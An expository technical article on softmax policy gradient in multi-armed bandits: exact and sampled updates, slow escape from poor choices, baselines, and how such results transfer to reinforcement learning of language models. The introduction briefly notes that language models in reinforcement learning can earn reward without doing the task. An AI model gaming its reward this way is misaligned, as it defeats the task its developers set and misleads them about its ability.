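# Bandit problems as testbeds for reinforcement learning, and how their results transfer to neural networks

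## Bandits, softmax policies and the step from a table to a network

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that led to high rewards. The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem of this kind. A learner repeatedly picks one of K options, called "arms" after the lever of a slot machine. Each pick yields a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it picked, and its choices do not change the arms.

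*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists recommendation, online advertising and adaptive experiments among the direct uses of bandits. Bandits can also help researchers study neural networks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning. In that second stage, they can earn reward without doing the task (reward hacking), narrow their answers to a single pattern, or do well on the training tasks and badly elsewhere. Such training is expensive and too complex to explain easily. A bandit under the same learning rule can often be solved by hand, but it takes separate evidence to show whether the network behaves as that solution predicts.

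### The exact learning rule

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a context before each choice, and the context determines which arm is good. The learner still receives a reward only for the action it chose (*OLIVIA*, 2026). In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) turned MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a contextual bandit. The image is the context, the ten digits are the arms, and the reward is 1 for the right digit and 0 for any other. The learner never sees the label. A bandit differs from full reinforcement learning, where an action also changes which situation comes next, as a move in chess does.

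The learner's rule for choosing is its policy, which gives each arm a probability. A softmax policy keeps one number per arm, the logit $\theta_a$, and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, because a constant added to all of them cancels. With two arms, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a gap of log 9, about 2.2. When one logit is far above the rest, its arm gets nearly all the probability, but no finite gap brings the probability of another arm to exactly zero. If every pair of context and arm has its own logit, the policy is a lookup table, or tabular, and learning in one context doesn't change the policy in the others.

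Now let $r(a)$ be the average reward of arm $a$. The policy's expected reward is $J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$, and a policy gradient method changes the logits in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Finding that direction takes two steps. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial \theta_b} = \pi(a)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi(b)\big)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same arm and 0 otherwise. So raising an arm's logit raises its own probability and takes probability away from the rest. Putting this into $J$ and collecting terms:

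$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_b} = \pi(b)\,r(b) - \pi(b)\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) = \pi(b)\,\big(r(b) - J\big)$$

The last bracket is the arm's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. Under the exact gradient, each update changes an arm's logit by its probability times its advantage times a learning rate, which can be set to 1 here. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes the version for problems with many states, where the formula has an additional factor for how often the policy visits each state.

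Suppose a softmax policy picks two arms with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.5 and 1. The mean reward is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, so the common arm has an advantage of −0.05 and the rare arm has an advantage of +0.45. The logit speeds are 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.045 and 0.1 × 0.45 = +0.045. They are equal and opposite because the rare arm's reward is nine times as far from the mean, but the policy picks that arm a ninth as often. With more arms, the speeds can differ in size, but they still sum to zero because the probability-weighted advantages always do.

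The exact gradient moves the policy in the right direction, but slowly. The probability of choosing the better arm rises by only about 0.008 per unit of time, which is why exact gradient learning can take so long to move away from a policy that almost always picks a worse arm.

### Learning from samples

The formula needs $r(a)$ for every arm, and a learner in an actual bandit does not have it. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, works from draws instead. Sample an arm $a$ from the policy, observe its reward $R$, subtract a baseline $b$ (any number that does not depend on which arm came up), and update:

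$$\Delta\theta_a = \eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,(R-b), \qquad \Delta\theta_c = -\eta\,\pi(c)\,(R-b) \quad \text{for every other arm } c$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, highlights the factor $1-\pi(a)$, which makes the change in the sampled action's logit large when that action was improbable and small when the policy was nearly certain to choose it. Averaged over samples, the update equals the exact gradient. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) show this for the version with no baseline in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*.

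Individual updates can differ sharply from that average. In the two-arm example, with no baseline and a learning rate of 1, nine draws in ten land on the common arm. Its reward of 0.5 is positive, so each of these draws raises its logit by 0.05, even though it is the worse arm. One draw in ten lands on the rare arm and raises its logit by 0.9. The average change for the rare arm is still 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. But training follows the individual draws, and in more than a third of runs the first ten all miss the better arm, with each miss making the next slightly more likely. With the mean reward of 0.55 as the baseline, both kinds of draw raise the better arm's logit, by 0.005 when the common arm is drawn and by 0.405 when the rare arm is drawn. Textbooks usually present baselines as a way to reduce noise, though Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*,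 argue that noise and curvature do not account for the learning dynamics of bandits.

The policy determines the data, and the data then change the policy. Proofs about the exact gradient do not cover this loop. Standard theory for noisy gradients does, but it guarantees only that learning reaches a point where the gradient vanishes. Mei and colleagues explain that this guarantee is weak in a bandit, because any policy that always plays the same arm has a zero gradient, however bad the arm. They proved the much stronger result that, with a small constant learning rate, the sampled algorithm converges to the best arm with probability 1. This happens because its updates cannot shrink an arm's probability faster than roughly 1/t, so every arm keeps being played. *Small steps no more* (2025) removes the condition that the learning rate be small.

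These theorems apply to infinitely long runs. Geodesic, a group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes what it learns, found in simulations that finite runs from the same starting point can end in quite different places. The spread was narrower with larger batches and smaller steps.

People who train language models cut the noise by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them. In RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. With $k$ responses, response $i$ gets the advantage

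$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

GRPO also clips large changes in probability and penalizes drift from a reference model. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and each wrong response −1/3, while GRPO gives about 1.73 and −0.58. The proportions are the same, so within one prompt this difference affects only the step size.

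GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards matters more across prompts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. If only one is right, GRPO scales the update by about 7.9, while RLOO scales it by 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as favouring questions whose answers vary little in correctness. When the answers are all right or all wrong, neither method gets a learning signal from the rewards.

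Even a group of responses gives only an estimate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out in *Rate or Fate?* that the random part of the movement shrinks as one over the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

### A prompt as context, a response as an arm

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each possible next token a probability, samples one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, in the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

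$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_j \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, the score normally arrives once, at the end.

Generating a response can be described at the level of tokens or of completions, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) presents both descriptions. At the token level, each token is an action and the text so far is the state, so the problem is sequential. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this description. At the completion level, the prompt is the context and the entire response is one arm, so the problem is a contextual bandit. *SPPO* (2026) uses this description to simplify training. With one decision per prompt, the auxiliary network that predicts future reward only has to estimate how solvable the prompt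 is.

Experimental evidence supports treating each response as a single action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) compared methods for training on human preferences and found that modelling partial responses brought no benefit. Plain policy gradient beat PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the more elaborate standard method of the time, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win-rate. They attribute this to pretraining, which already concentrates the model's probability on a few sensible continuations, so the noise that PPO is designed to suppress is mostly absent. This concentration also limits the analogy, since a bandit that starts with equal probabilities does not represent a pretrained model well.

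Treating a whole response as one bandit action is exact for REINFORCE. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so REINFORCE on the whole response gives the same update as REINFORCE on every token with the final reward attached to each. The analogy is no longer exact when one also assumes a tabular policy, with a separate parameter for each response.

A language model has too many possible responses to give each one a free logit, as a table does. Zeng and colleagues give Llama 3's vocabulary as 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. Responses that open with the same words also share the probabilities of those words, so a reward for one tends to raise the probabilities of the others. To handle this, Rad and colleagues sort responses into a few "reasoning modes", the standard routes to a solution, and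 treat each mode as an arm with its own effective logit. This simplification seems sensible, but nothing in a network guarantees that these effective logits change the way the entries of a table would.

A network also differs from a table in sharing weights across prompts. Li splits the gradient into two factors. The first is how the logits should change given the reward, which is the same for a table and a network. The second is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each logit responds to each weight. It is trivial for a table, but in a network it spreads an update made on one prompt to every prompt that relies on the same weights.

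Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured some of this overlap by comparing the models' internal feature vectors on different inputs. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the average similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Two different contexts in a table would score 0. Tomihari then proved that if these similarities are never negative, one component of each update favours the sampled token above all others in every context, whether or not it suits them. That may be part of the reason why language models grow more confident and less varied in this kind of training. (Sharing is also what lets a network handle inputs it has never met, and a table cannot do that at all.)

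The formula above also assumes steps proportional to the gradient, whereas the default optimiser for language models, according to Zeng and colleagues, is AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A gradient of 0.045 and one of 0.0045 can then produce steps of similar length. Predictions about which way the policy moves may still hold, but predictions about how fast it moves are more likely to fail. In the two-armed example, exact gradients with steps of fixed length would close the gap between the logits at a constant rate, even near a corner.

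All of this applies to a single prompt with a single reply. When a model uses tools, their output affects its later actions, so the whole exchange is harder to treat as one arm.

### From the table upwards

One reason to start from a table, despite its omissions, is that it yields exact answers. *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (Walton, 2020) shows in about a page that when a policy starts from equal probabilities and follows the exact gradient in continuous time, the total reward lost by not always playing the best arm grows only with the logarithm of time. Nobody has a comparable formula for a transformer, the type of network behind language models.

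A table also lets a researcher remove possible causes of a result one at a time. Osband ran some bandits with exact gradients, so sampling noise could not explain any difference between two algorithms. Repeating a tabular experiment takes little compute, too. Osband averaged over 100 random seeds for the bandits and for MNIST, 30 for a small transformer, and 3 per task for simulated robot control. When outcomes depend on early random draws, three runs provide rather little evidence about how often something happens.

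The usual next step after a table is linear features. A few numbers describe each arm, and the arm's logit is a weighted sum of them, so many arms share the same few weights. With exact gradients, a tabular policy always reaches the best arm eventually, but a policy with linear features may not. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four arms that pay 9, 8, 7 and 6 and have two features each. In one arrangement, following the exact gradient leads to the best arm from any starting weights. If the features of the second and third arms are swapped, it never gets there from some starting weights. It can settle on the arm that pays 8, because every path from there to the arm that pays 9 first lowers the expected reward.

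The two arrangements differ in whether any choice of weights can rank the arms in order of their rewards, and in the second, none can. Sharing alone causes the problem, since these examples contain no noise and no deep network.

The next step is small networks on images. Osband's MNIST learner has two layers and 100 hidden units. Its features are no longer fixed, and updates for thousands of contexts change the same weights. A researcher can still use the hidden labels to compute the ideal update and compare it with the actual one. Small transformers on artificial tasks follow. Osband's has to reverse a sequence, which in the basic version has ten symbols from an alphabet of two. This adds token-by-token generation but leaves only 1,024 possible outputs. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) also moves from a bandit to MNIST to the reversal task, with a different algorithm. The last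 step is a pretrained language model, where the initial probabilities come from an enormous body of text and nobody can list the arms.

Osband acknowledges that the experiments with neural networks violate every assumption of the tabular analysis, which "isolates mechanism rather than modeling the full applications".

### Direction, size and remedy

A bandit result can carry over to a neural network in several senses, some much harder to satisfy than others. In the weakest sense, the bandit correctly predicts whether some quantity rises or falls in the network. In a stronger sense, it also predicts magnitudes, such as the rate of a change or the threshold at which behaviour flips. In a third sense, a change to the algorithm that helps in the bandit also helps in the network.

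Rad and colleagues studied what happens when the program that grades answers makes mistakes. In their bandit, the direction of learning depends on the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Accuracy rises when this difference is above zero and falls when it is below. They then trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python problems, deliberately corrupting the rewards, and found the same direction and threshold on held-out problems.

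This threshold is an easy test. If the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the reward holds no information about correctness, so the expected gradient is zero in any architecture. A harder test is the prediction that training takes roughly twice as many steps with a grader that scores 0.5 as with a perfect one. Speed could depend on details of the table that don't carry over to a network, so a network that matched the predicted curve would be much better evidence for the bandit model than one whose learning only changed direction at a score of zero.

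A fix can work in a network for reasons unrelated to the bandit that inspired it, for instance because it happens to act like a better learning rate. A correct explanation can also lead to a fix that does nothing, if some other obstacle matters more at scale. Checking whether the explanation holds in the network therefore requires measuring the supposed mechanism there as well as the final score. Osband did this on MNIST by comparing updates with the ideal direction. The algorithm tested, a reweighting of the policy gradient worked out on bandits, also helped on the reversal task and on simulated control. Osband leaves open whether it would help in the large-scale training of language models.

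## Slow escape from a wrong choice under exact gradients

A tabular softmax policy that follows the exact gradient always ends up choosing the best action, provided training keeps visiting every state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, but gave no rate. A year later, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proved that the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) then proved, in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, that the same exact-gradient algorithm can need an exponential number of updates to get even moderately close to that reward. Both results can hold because the 1/t is multiplied by a constant that can be enormous.

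### What the constant hides

For a bandit, the argument behind the 1/t rate is short. Let δ be the shortfall, meaning the best arm's reward minus the policy's average reward. The best arm's own component of the gradient is its probability times δ, so the whole gradient is at least that long. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, each update raises the average reward by at least a fifth of the gradient's squared length. If c is the lowest probability the best arm ever has during training, each update removes at least c²δ²/5 from the shortfall, and it follows that

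$$\delta_t \le \frac{5}{c^2\,t}$$

When the policy starts with equal probabilities on K arms, the best arm's probability never falls, so c is 1/K and the bound is 5K²/t. For three arms that is 45/t. If the best arm's probability ever falls to 0.01, the bound becomes 50,000/t, which is uninformative for the first 50,000 updates because the shortfall cannot exceed 1. The proof guarantees that c is above zero but does not give a minimum value. A better analysis could not improve the 1/t rate, because *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* also proves that the shortfall eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the two best arms.

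The exponential result concerns problems with many states and delayed rewards. Let γ be the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, so that 1/(1−γ) is roughly how many steps ahead matter. Li and colleagues constructed a problem with S states in which the average shortfall stays above 0.07 for at least

$$\frac{a}{\eta}\; S^{\,2^{\,b/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates, where η is the step size and a and b are fixed positive constants. The conditions look harmless: no state has more than three actions, the policy starts with equal probabilities, and training starts equally often from every state.

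The important states form a chain. In each one the policy can stop and collect about 0.5, or move along the chain for no immediate reward. Moving along is worth nearly 1, but only if the policy already makes the right decisions further on. Until then it is worse than stopping, so the gradient lowers the probability of moving along. By the time the later decisions are right, that probability is so small that recovering takes far longer than the later decisions took to become right. The number of updates each state needs is at least about the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places further along. If one state took 1,000 updates, then (ignoring constants) the states two, four and six places earlier would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

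The construction is extreme, but its main feature is common. For example, a language model that cannot yet finish a proof gets no reward for the opening step.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, cite this theorem when they describe escape from a bad corner of a bandit as exponentially slow. Strictly, the proof needs the chain, and a single bandit that starts from equal probabilities obeys the 5K²/t bound. The better reference for a single bandit is a theorem by Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020): from some starting points, a policy stays near a worse arm for at least

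$$\frac{C}{\Delta\cdot\pi(a^*)}$$

updates, where π(a\*) is the best arm's initial probability and C is a positive constant. An exponential does appear here, but it comes from the softmax, because an arm's probability shrinks exponentially as its logit falls behind. With two arms, the time to escape is roughly 1/(2Δπ(a\*)). If the better arm's logit is 10 behind, that is about 11,000/Δ. If it is 20 behind, it is over 240 million/Δ.

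### Three arms, two of them nearly equal

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* includes a small run that shows the problem well. Three arms pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so it nearly always picks the worst arm. The mean reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 0.149. The advantages are therefore 0.851, 0.751 and −0.049, and multiplying each by its arm's probability gives the logit speeds:

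| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Logit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0085 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.0376 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

The best arm has the largest advantage, but the second-best arm is initially five times as likely, and its logit rises more than four times as fast. With a step size of 2/5, the second-best arm has over half the probability after about 40 updates, while the best arm has about 3%. The best arm's probability then falls to a fraction of a percent, and the policy takes more than 7,000 updates to leave the second-best arm. For most of that time the average reward stays close to 0.9, so anyone watching the reward curve could easily conclude that training had finished.

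Swapping the first two starting probabilities, to give 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, brings the policy close to optimal after only about 100 updates. The initial logit speeds are 0.0424, 0.0075 and −0.0498. Both starts put 94% on the worst arm and differ only in how they divide the remaining 6% between the other two.

### How worse arms strengthen the favoured one

Once the second-best arm has the highest probability, the worst arm helps to keep it there. With probabilities of 0.01 for the best arm, 0.94 for the second-best and 0.05 for the worst, the mean reward is 0.861. The second-best arm's advantage is then +0.039, and its logit rises at a rate of 0.037. The best arm has a larger advantage, 0.139, but its logit rises at only 0.0014. If the worst arm is removed and its 5% goes to the second-best arm, the mean reward becomes 0.901, so the second-best arm is slightly below average and its logit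 starts to fall. It was above average only because the worst arm lowered the mean, an effect Mei and Osband call self-trapping.

The same arithmetic shows where the trap ends. Number the arms from best to worst, and suppose the policy is almost entirely on arm 2. Then arm 2's logit speed is about π(3)(r(2) − r(3)) − π(1)(r(1) − r(2)), and arm 1's is about π(1)(r(1) − r(2)). Arm 1 is at least as fast when

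$$\frac{\pi(1)}{\pi(3)} \;\ge\; \frac{r(2)-r(3)}{2\,\big(r(1)-r(2)\big)}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the best arm has to become four times as likely as the worst one before it gains on the favourite. With their probabilities at 0.01 and 0.05, the ratio is only 0.2. The ratio keeps rising because the worst arm's logit falls while the best arm's slowly rises. Once the ratio passes 4, the best arm's probability only grows, so the trap is temporary under exact gradients.

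A smaller gap between the top two arms makes the bad region larger. If the second arm paid 0.99, the threshold would be 44.5. Mei and Osband simulated a similar bandit with gaps from 0.5 down to 0.01, starting close to the second-best arm, and found that the escape time grew faster than in proportion to 1/Δ. (A ratio below the threshold does not guarantee a trap, though. The lucky start above has a ratio of about 0.05 and escapes quickly, because it never gets near the second arm's corner.)

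Worse arms only partly explain the slow escape. Mei and colleagues measured escape times in a bandit where every arm except the best gave the same reward, so no arm was worse than the favoured one. Escape time still grew in inverse proportion to the best arm's initial probability. The gradient multiplies each arm's advantage by its probability, so a low-probability arm gains probability slowly even when nothing is strengthening the favoured arm.

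Mei and Osband first trained a small network for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give one fixed wrong digit for every MNIST image. They then trained it on the MNIST contextual bandit with 10,000 steps of ordinary policy gradient, using 100 runs per setting. The final error rose steadily with the length of the first stage. So a network that is more deeply committed to a wrong answer recovers more slowly, even with Adam, which might have been expected to reduce the slowdown because it rescales steps, as AdamW does.

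But the MNIST experiment cannot show worse arms strengthening a wrong favourite on the same image, because every wrong digit gets a reward of 0 and so none is worse than the favourite. Wrong answers also all get the same reward in RLVR when the grader gives only 0 or 1. With partial credit, such as a score for the share of tests passed, a mediocre solution can be above average because the model's other attempts are worse. The bandit analysis predicts the full trap in that case, which the MNIST experiment does not test.

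The throttling also makes a learned preference slow to undo. In *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) considered two actions worth 1 and 0, trained a policy for n updates from equal probabilities, and then reversed the values. They proved that policy gradient needs at least n further updates to return to equal probabilities. If the step size shrinks as one over the square root of the number of updates, it needs roughly 3n. If developers discovered halfway through training that a reward favoured the wrong behaviour and corrected it, the second half of the run would, under this model, at best return the policy to its starting point. Real corrections rarely reverse every reward exactly, so this is at most a guide to the order of magnitude.

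### From the table to features and wide layers

The guarantees above assume a table. With linear features, a policy may never reach the best arm, as the four-armed example in the previous section showed. Lin and colleagues proved that it does reach the best arm, from any starting weights, under three conditions. The rewards must all differ. Some choice of weights must rank the arms in the order of their rewards. The last condition concerns the feature vectors φ: for any arm i that pays more than both j and k,

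$$\langle \phi_i-\phi_j,\; \phi_{a^*}-\phi_k\rangle \;\ge\; 0$$

with strict inequality if i is the best arm a\* or if j and k are the same arm. The angle brackets denote the inner product of two vectors. Moving the weights along φᵢ − φⱼ favours arm i over arm j, and the inner product is the effect of that move on the best arm's lead over arm k. So the condition requires that learning "i beats j" never sets the best arm back against an inferior one. A table satisfies it automatically.

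Lin and colleagues show that features that can represent the rewards accurately are neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to reach the best arm. Take three arms with rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). Weights of 1.5 and 1 reproduce the rewards exactly, yet from some starting weights the policy never reaches the best arm. The second feature causes the problem, because raising its weight is the way to favour the second arm over the third, but this also raises the third arm's score and leaves the first arm's unchanged. Conversely, in the four-arm example where the policy always reaches the best arm, the features fit the rewards very badly.

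Under the three conditions, the 1/t rate still holds, even with sampled rewards, if the step size is small enough for the problem. These conditions are easy to get wrong. A 2023 theorem used a weaker one, and the same researchers later found a counterexample.

The theorem is hard to apply to a language model because it covers only fixed features and a single context, and nobody could check its last condition for every triple of possible responses.

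Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, allowed the features to change. They studied a network with one hidden layer in the limit of infinitely many neurons, where they could describe training as the movement of a distribution of neurons (the "mean-field" description). They proved that if training converges, it converges to the optimal policy. Roughly, the initial weights are spread so widely that some neurons can always reduce whatever error remains, so training can stop only when no error is left.

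The theorem assumes convergence and gives no rate, so it allows plateaus of any length. It also assumes exact gradients, vanishingly small steps, neurons that can jointly approximate any function, and an entropy bonus. In the paper's experiments with 800 neurons, the error fell steadily in every run, but at different speeds. Real networks have finite width and usually many layers, and they learn from samples in steps of finite size. Fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights, which were not chosen to be broadly spread. It seems fair to treat the theorem as evidence that flexible features can remove permanent traps, but not as evidence about slow ones.

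### Remedies and what they cost

Entropy regularisation is the most familiar remedy. It adds τ times the policy's entropy to the objective, which penalises near-certainty. The shortfall on the new objective then shrinks by a constant factor per update, much faster than 1/t. But it also changes the optimum, as *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) points out for exploration bonuses as well. In a bandit, the new optimum makes each arm's probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the arm's reward. For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 with τ = 0.2, the optimal policy chooses the best arm only 62% of the time and the second-best 37%.

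Lowering τ to 0.05 raises the best arm's probability to 88%, but it also weakens the protection. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proposes training with the entropy term until the best arm leads, then switching the term off. The bound on the length of that first stage grows like e^(1/τ), so lowering τ from 0.2 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by about three million. Agarwal and colleagues used a log barrier, which penalizes small probabilities more harshly and gives a guarantee polynomial in the size of the problem. But halving the error then takes four times as many updates, compared with twice as many at a 1/t rate.

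Natural policy gradient changes the direction of the update but not the objective. For a tabular policy, it cancels the factor that slows updates to rarely chosen arms, so each logit changes at a rate equal to its arm's advantage. In the three-armed run, those rates are 0.851, 0.751 and −0.049. The best arm's logit gains on the second-best's at a constant 0.1 per unit of time and catches up after about 40 updates of size 2/5. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states and actions.

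For a network, the exact method requires a correction matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so practical versions approximate it. When the policy class is restricted, the guarantee also includes an approximation error that further training does not remove. A learner working from samples has to divide by the probability of the arm it drew, which makes updates from rare arms very noisy.

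Li and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain the practical success of PPO, which descends from natural gradient. That may hold for games and robots. But plain policy gradient did better than PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison on language models, so slow escape from policies that put nearly all their probability on a wrong choice was probably not what limited learning there.

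Another option is to replace the softmax with the escort transform of Mei and colleagues, which makes an arm's probability proportional to |θ|^p. The throttling factor becomes π^(1−1/p), so with p = 2 an arm with probability 0.01 learns at a tenth of full speed, compared with a hundredth under the softmax. At p = 1 the throttling disappears. In a three-armed bandit with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the escort versions avoided the long plateau. But their error bound grows with the number of arms, as K^(1/p), and no parameter may start at zero. A pretrained language model would be awkward to convert, since its logits encode probabilities through the softmax.

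Laroche and Tachet des Combes studied two more drastic changes. The first adjusts the probabilities directly and projects them back so that they sum to one. It reaches the optimum in a finite number of updates, but nobody has a ready way to differentiate through the projection in a neural network. The second trains the policy as a classifier whose label is the action with the highest estimated value. After 10,000 updates in the wrong direction with a step size of 0.4, it recovers in at most about 24 updates. But it needs a value estimate for every action, and an update can lower the expected reward. A modified version prevents updates from lowering the expected reward in the tabular case, but they judge neither version of the classifier compatible with sampled updates.

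Mei and Osband keep the softmax and shrink the contribution of rare, below-average actions. This stops a tabular policy from trapping itself, but it can leave the policy at a wrong mixture of actions when states share parameters.

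## How the baseline changes what is learned

The slow escapes in the previous section happen under exact gradients, where a baseline has no effect. It matters once the learner works from samples. The textbook view that it only reduces noise rests on a short proof that it leaves the average update unchanged. Averaged over arms drawn from the policy, the contribution of a baseline b is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(a) \;=\; b\sum_a \nabla\pi(a) \;=\; b\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

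because the probabilities always sum to 1. The proof requires b to be the same whichever arm comes up. (An update rule in a later section breaks this condition on purpose.) It also requires the arms to come from the policy that the update is changing.

### Equal noise, different outcomes

Chung and colleagues showed that a baseline can determine where learning ends up even when both conditions hold. Their simplest case uses natural policy gradient on two arms that pay 1 and 0. Let p be the probability of drawing the better arm, α the step size and b the baseline. Drawing the better arm changes the log-odds in its favour by α(1−b)/p, and drawing the worse arm changes them by αb/(1−p). The average change is α for every b.

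Suppose p is 0.5. With a baseline of −1, the log-odds change by +4α when the better arm is drawn and by −2α when the worse one is. With a baseline of 2, the changes are −2α and +4α respectively. The mean and variance of the change are the same for both baselines, but with the low baseline every draw makes the chosen arm more likely to be drawn again, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour, while with the high baseline every draw makes it less likely.

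Commitment to an arm reinforces itself because the policy chooses its own data. With a baseline of −1, each draw of the worse arm divides the better arm's odds by at least e^α, which makes another bad draw more likely. During an unbroken run of bad draws, p shrinks so fast that the chance of never drawing the better arm again stays above zero. Chung and colleagues ran this bandit 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and the share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

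With two arms, the minimum-variance baseline prevents the policy from settling on the worse arm, but with three arms the policy can still settle on a suboptimal one. Chung and colleagues used arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the policy with about 88% probability on the worst arm and under 1% on the best. They compared the minimum-variance baseline with two others, one 0.5 higher and one 0.5 lower, which have the same variance as each other. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, while some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the arm paying 0.7.

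The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, the reward of the second-best arm, and then drawing that arm increases its probability. Chung and colleagues proved that this can trap the policy permanently. They also proved that a baseline between 0.7 and 1, the reward of the best arm, makes the policy converge to the best arm with probability 1, despite having higher variance. With such a baseline, every draw either increases the probability of the best arm or decreases the probability of one of the others.

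The permanent trap occurs with natural policy gradient but not with plain policy gradient, which takes smaller steps near a corner and eventually reaches the better of the two arms. Even so, in Chung and colleagues' simulations, a negative baseline could leave plain policy gradient near the worse arm for a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that natural policy gradient converges when the baseline is the policy's average reward. The variance remains unbounded, but this baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

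Chung and colleagues found the same pattern in a small four-room maze with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best in the furthest room. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster, and with the lowest baseline the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. The maze is a tabular problem, so the experiment extends the result to sequences of decisions but not to neural networks.

### When another policy supplies the data

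One remedy Chung and colleagues propose is to draw arms from a separate behaviour policy μ that keeps trying every arm, and to multiply each update by the importance weight π(a)/μ(a). The weights restore the correct average update, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) shows that a constant baseline then cancels out of that average again. For a language model, however, a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and over thousands of tokens it can become enormous or shrink almost to zero. Many methods therefore truncate it, apply it token by token or leave it out.

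Language-model training is often off-policy, even when this is unintended. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. The software that generates responses often runs an older copy of the model, and even with identical weights it can compute slightly different probabilities from the training software.

Without importance weights, the baseline changes the average update. Write V for the baseline and V^μ for the behaviour policy's mean reward. In a bandit with a softmax policy, the average change to the logit of arm y is

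$$\sum_a \mu(a)\big(r(a)-V\big)\big(\mathbf 1[a=y]-\pi(y)\big) \;=\; \mu(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)\;-\;\big(V^\mu-V\big)\,\pi(y)$$

The first term on the right stays constant as long as μ does, and the second is feedback from the current policy. If V is below V^μ, the feedback holds an arm's logit back more as the arm becomes more probable. If V equals V^μ, the feedback disappears and each logit changes at a constant rate indefinitely, so the arm whose logit rises fastest eventually takes all the probability. If V is above V^μ, the feedback reinforces whichever arm is already probable.

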